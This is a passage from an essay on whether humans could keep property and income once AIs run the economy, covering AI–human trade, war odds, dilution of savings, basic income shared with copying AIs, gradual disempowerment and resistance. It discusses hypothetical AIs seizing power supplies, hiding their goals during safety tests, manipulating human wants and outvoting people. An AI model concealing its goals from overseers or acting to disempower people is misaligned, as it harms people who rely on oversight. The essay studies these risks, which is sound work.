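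Salib and Goldstein recognise that their argument depends on people having something to sell. Even if AIs were better at every task, they might hire people to free up a scarce resource for more valuable work. An AI short of chips could pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But people need energy, so if that were the scarce resource, an AI would do better to seize the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". Shulman's mature economy, limited by sunlight and waste heat, looks much more like the second case.

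Assadi's argument doesn't depend on people working, so it is better suited to a world where they live on what they own. Salib and Goldstein's argument is more useful in the years before that, while human labour still has some value. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their workings private, since each of these rights could upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

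They also argue that war destroys resources. In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% and should accept any peace that gives it more. This argument protects people less if AIs are stronger. If AIs were 99% sure of winning, they could expect 79.2% from war, and would prefer peace only if it left people no more than 20.8%. If they could also win without destroying anything, people could keep at most 1%. AIs might therefore never need to attack, because people who understood the odds would hand over most of their property to avoid a war.

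### AIs that want people to survive

Assadi also argues that paying AIs would give companies a reason to solve alignment. A company that had to pay its AIs wages could recover the cost of training them only if the AIs chose to give some of the money back. Filan objected that a company able to make its AIs do that could presumably make them respect people directly. Assadi thinks early AIs will be fairly easy to align but that their successors' values will drift, so property rights would take over as alignment weakened.

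This is in tension with his main argument. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if a company programmed an AI to send it every dollar it earned, the AI's rights would be "empty shells". Such an AI would own nothing, so it would lose nothing if property rights collapsed in general. To give AIs a stake in the system, companies would have to let them keep a good part of their wages. Assadi suggests a compromise in which the company owns part of the AI's earnings and the AI keeps the rest.

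Assadi points readers to the economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), whose title sums up Assadi's own approach. Shulman's proposal relies more on values. He saw that his untaxable endowment for existing people would have to last a very long time. If AIs think a million times faster than people, they experience a million years in each calendar year, during which their views, politics and laws could change.

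Ordinary stability would not be nearly enough. If the endowment had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in each subjective year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a single calendar year. A 90% chance would require a risk of about one in ten million per subjective year. These figures assume an independent risk each year, which Shulman's idea was meant to prevent. He wanted the first AIs to prefer that people survive, even though people are expensive to keep, and to arrange later institutions so that nobody could reverse the decision. He thought the AIs' superhuman forecasting would help them do this.

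Even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for AIs to leave people all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, provided that the preference lasted and no stronger motive opposed it. If the AIs had the rest of the solar system, they would give up only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. That arrangement would make people rich by today's standards, but it wouldn't protect anybody's claim to a galaxy.

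Designed motives would also work where Assadi's argument fails, with a single dominant AI. Such an AI has no reason to fear a precedent, but it could still want people to live well. It would be hard to know whether it did. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said AI could become more transparent than people, so that rival parties could verify how it works. He expected advanced AI assistants to eventually help researchers understand other AIs' motives, but he warned that present systems give the answers that training has rewarded. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models concealed their goals during safety tests.

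Current checks on AIs' motives fall well short of what the endowment would need. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought Anthropic was probably right that misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it wasn't confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk. That reassurance wouldn't extend to AIs capable of running the whole economy. People would need evidence about those AIs' motives before handing over control, because afterwards they might be unable to act on it.

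## Could people lose their wealth while the law is kept?

People could end up with very little even if no government or AI ever broke the law. Their property could grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, the schemes that pay them could take on more claimants, or lawmakers could change what owners are allowed to keep. The first two are forms of dilution, in which a person's share of total wealth shrinks without anyone taking anything from them.

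### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year in an economy that doubles every year. After ten years the savings are 1.6 times as large and the economy is 1,024 times as large. The saver is richer, but their share of the economy is 0.16% of what it was.

A saver might earn little because they own a fixed-rate bond, or an old factory whose products sell for less each year. The obvious remedy is to own a share of everything, but this is difficult because index funds mostly buy companies already on the stock exchange, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new private firms. A firm that can grow quickly from a small start has little need to sell shares to outsiders.

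*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge for a historical parallel. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs, partly because they understood farming better than industry. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. But he didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. AIs that ran companies would likewise know more about them than human shareholders did. If the law let AIs own property, they could keep some of the profits and reinvest them.

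The damage depends on how much of their share the old owners lose each time the economy doubles. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 10¹³ watts, and it would take about 41 doublings to reach the limits Shulman describes, first on Earth and then across the solar system. If the owners lost 1% of their share at each doubling, they would still have 66% of everything at the end. If they lost 10%, they would have only 1.3%, but their wealth would have grown about 29 billion-fold. If they lost half, their wealth would not grow. This calculation treats wealth as proportional to energy use. The losses might also continue after growth stopped.

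Many aristocrats adapted. Some became industrialists, and a moderately rich descendant today can buy medicine and travel that no eighteenth-century duke could. Revolutions and land reforms ruined many other families, so the survivors alone are not a fair sample. But the ruined families lost their property to open seizure, so they are not examples of dilution either.

The aristocrats also owned land, the one asset Shulman expects to become scarce. Land mattered less after 1800 because a factory could produce far more per acre than a farm. In the mature economy he describes, industry has filled the available space and land is valuable again, so the comparison with the aristocrats fits the boom better than the period after it. People who kept their land throughout could do extremely well, but any who sold it to cover living costs might never be able to buy it back.

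People could hire AIs to manage their money. If these were as capable as the AIs running the companies, and faithful to their owners, people would not suffer from the landlords' ignorance. This would require alignment to succeed and ordinary savers to be able to afford good AIs.

Even obedient AIs could move wealth out of human hands. Suppose a billionaire sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AIs in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and tells them to reinvest whatever its discoveries earn. The foundation could outgrow every human fortune while doing what its founder asked. If he changed his mind, he might have no legal way to get the money back.

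Whether a small share is a loss depends on what people want to buy. A small share matters little for goods that machines can make more of. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy in the ten-year example, savings that once bought a hectare would buy 16 square metres.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even if virtual entertainment and pleasure-inducing drugs are cheap. Tenants would be exposed to these rising prices, while someone who owned a home and farmland outright would be fairly safe as long as they could pay the taxes on them.

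Governments can avoid the problem of choosing investments by taxing all profits, for example at 20%, because the tax also covers new companies that no saver has heard of. People who live on a fixed share of that revenue will keep up with the economy whichever companies succeed. This is a good reason to rely on transfers, as Shulman does, rather than on private savings. But each person's payment also depends on how many others are entitled to one.

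### A basic income shared with AIs

Shulman described to 80,000 Hours how a generous basic income could collapse. In his example, a state divides part of its income from natural resources equally among 10 billion people, who all become very rich. Then a trillion AIs qualify for the same payment. Some spend it on copying themselves, perhaps 1,000 times each, and the copies do the same, so AIs that behave this way make up a growing share of the population. The payment falls towards the running cost of the cheapest AI that qualifies, which may be tiny compared with what a person needs.

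His energy figures start with a million watts each for 10 billion people, or 10¹⁶ watts in total. If the state shares out 1% of that, each person gets 10,000 watts, several times what the average person uses now. Once a trillion AIs also get equal shares, each share drops to 99 watts. That is too little to live on, because a human body uses about 100 watts and growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. Sharing out all 10¹⁶ watts would give each person and AI 9,900 watts at first, but if each AI then made 1,000 copies, the share would fall to about 10 watts.

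Shulman concluded that humans need "some degree of stable favouritism", because the resources that keep one person alive could support many AIs. He expected people to foresee the danger with the help of AI advisers and choose safer arrangements, such as the protected endowment. A state could also limit payments to humans, or limit how many copies may claim them.

Those arrangements raise a fairness problem if AIs have interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that some would, and show how ordinary principles then conflict. Equal payments would eventually fall below what humans need. Payments meant to benefit each recipient equally would also go mostly to AIs, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. Paying humans more would favour them over beings with at least equal moral status and greater need. Limiting copying would restrict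 AIs' reproduction in a way most people would reject for themselves.

States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, so some favouritism is familiar. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing many human groups. It would also not be enough to say that we owe more to members of our own communities, because an AI colleague or assistant might belong to those communities more fully than a stranger on the other side of the world.

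They suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans who had the AIs' abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share their voting power with the copies. By this test, a limit on copying need not be prejudice against AIs. The test is less helpful once the copies exist, since a child born in breach of a birth limit would still need food. Any limit would therefore have to apply before the copies are made.

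Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. They suggest that ordinary people might find this at least 90% as desirable as having everything. 0.01% of the solar system's resources would be about 200,000 times what the Earth has. But humans would find it difficult to keep their share in a democracy where AIs had equal votes, because AIs would soon form an enormous majority and control both transfer payments and property law.

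### Taxes that people could not pay

An AI majority could drive people off their land without confiscating any of it. For example, it could tax away the full rent on every plot. A company on a plot that yields $40 of rent a year can pay the tax and carry on. Someone who lives on an equally good plot and grows vegetables there owes the same $40 but earns almost no money from the land, so they have to leave. A heavy tax on energy or raw materials would have a similar effect.

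Shulman also favours this tax, as a way to fund redistribution. At the same rate, it can make people rich or ruin them, depending on who receives the revenue. If the state divides it equally among people, someone with an average amount of land gets back the $40 they paid, and anyone with less land comes out ahead. If 100 AIs per person also claim equal shares, each person gets only about 40 cents.

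AIs would own land too, so those that voted for the tax might worry that they would fall behind and be unable to pay it. But this would probably restrain them less than the fear of setting a precedent for robbery, since governments already tax land and efficient companies could expect to afford the tax. A constitution could exempt each person's home and the energy and food they need. This would cost little in such a rich economy, but the exemption would last only as long as voters or courts upheld it.

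All of this could happen even if AIs couldn't vote, because human politicians might approve such taxes if they came to depend on AI companies more than on people.

### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work and make the decisions. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because no economy or state has ever run without people.

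Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because they want money, and the customer has money mainly because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies have good reason to make what people want. If wages disappeared and AIs did more of the buying, companies would make more of what AIs needed. Firms that waited for human approval would tend to lose out to competitors that didn't wait.

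A culture's dependence on people also limits how harmful it can become. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but AIs could keep spreading it after it had ruined the people who believed it. AIs might also become persuasive enough to reliably change what people want. That would threaten property directly, because AIs could then get people to sell or give away what they own. The law protects children from adults who would exploit such an advantage, and adults might need similar protection from AIs.

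The state would stop needing people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, as in the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues add that AIs might draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand without AI help. An owner could then have a valid right but no practical way to tell whether anyone had violated it.

Losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Weaker regulation raises their profits, which pay for more lobbying. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulation by AIs, it gains more control over what they see and hear.

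No AI has to plan any of this, because companies, officials and consumers can bring it about by following their ordinary incentives. A court can order a thief to return stolen property, but it has no reason to reverse a voluntary sale or a properly enacted tax. AIs' fear of setting a bad precedent wouldn't protect people either, since nobody has broken a rule. The main advantage of a slow decline is that people have time to notice and respond, whereas a robot army could take everything in a day.

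Economic forecasts often leave these changes out. They tend to treat property rights as fixed, although a right is often just an entry in a database that a state or company maintains, and its value depends on whether anyone will enforce it. They also tend to assume that human wants drive spending and that AIs have no purposes of their own. If a forecast needs ten such assumptions, and each independently has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 0.6%. That probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the assumptions would be true or false together, and a false one doesn't always change the conclusion. But it is a good reason not to treat a forecast of who will own future wealth as a prediction that people will own it.

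### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of a gradual process underestimate people's ability to change course. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the process but omit feedback that would slow or reverse it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods may act long before it can. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the technology arrives.

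Jedlička is right that the original paper says little about political conflict. But it does discuss why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check. It argues that the same pressures would weaken all three. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, only that history could go in many more directions. Some of those could be worse for owners, as in the bank run he describes, which destroys the savings that customers were trying to protect.

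The timing of resistance probably matters most. Strikes work only while somebody needs the strikers' labour, and protests work best while the police might sympathise. People who resist early could use this leverage to win rules that outlast it, but if they wait, they might have no leverage left.

One proposal for such rules would let AIs hold wealth openly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends that the law recognise "A-corps", companies run by AIs that could own property, make contracts and pay damages. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. It replies that the gains from automation have to go to someone, and that without A-corps they would probably go to the few companies that develop and own AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, while humans kept the vote and the power to regulate.

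A public register of A-corps would make the tax easier to collect, since officials would know what each company owned. But the reply depends on a government that still answers to people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that accountability to weaken. The reply is most convincing for the early years, when A-corps own little and governments still depend on human voters and workers.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AIs may own, speeding up democratic procedures, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, because such limits reduce output, companies will try to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind others.

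Small payments to people would barely slow a country's growth, but requiring human approval for every important business decision might slow it a great deal, because people think so much more slowly than AIs. Competition is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to lose control of the economy than to expect them to become poor.
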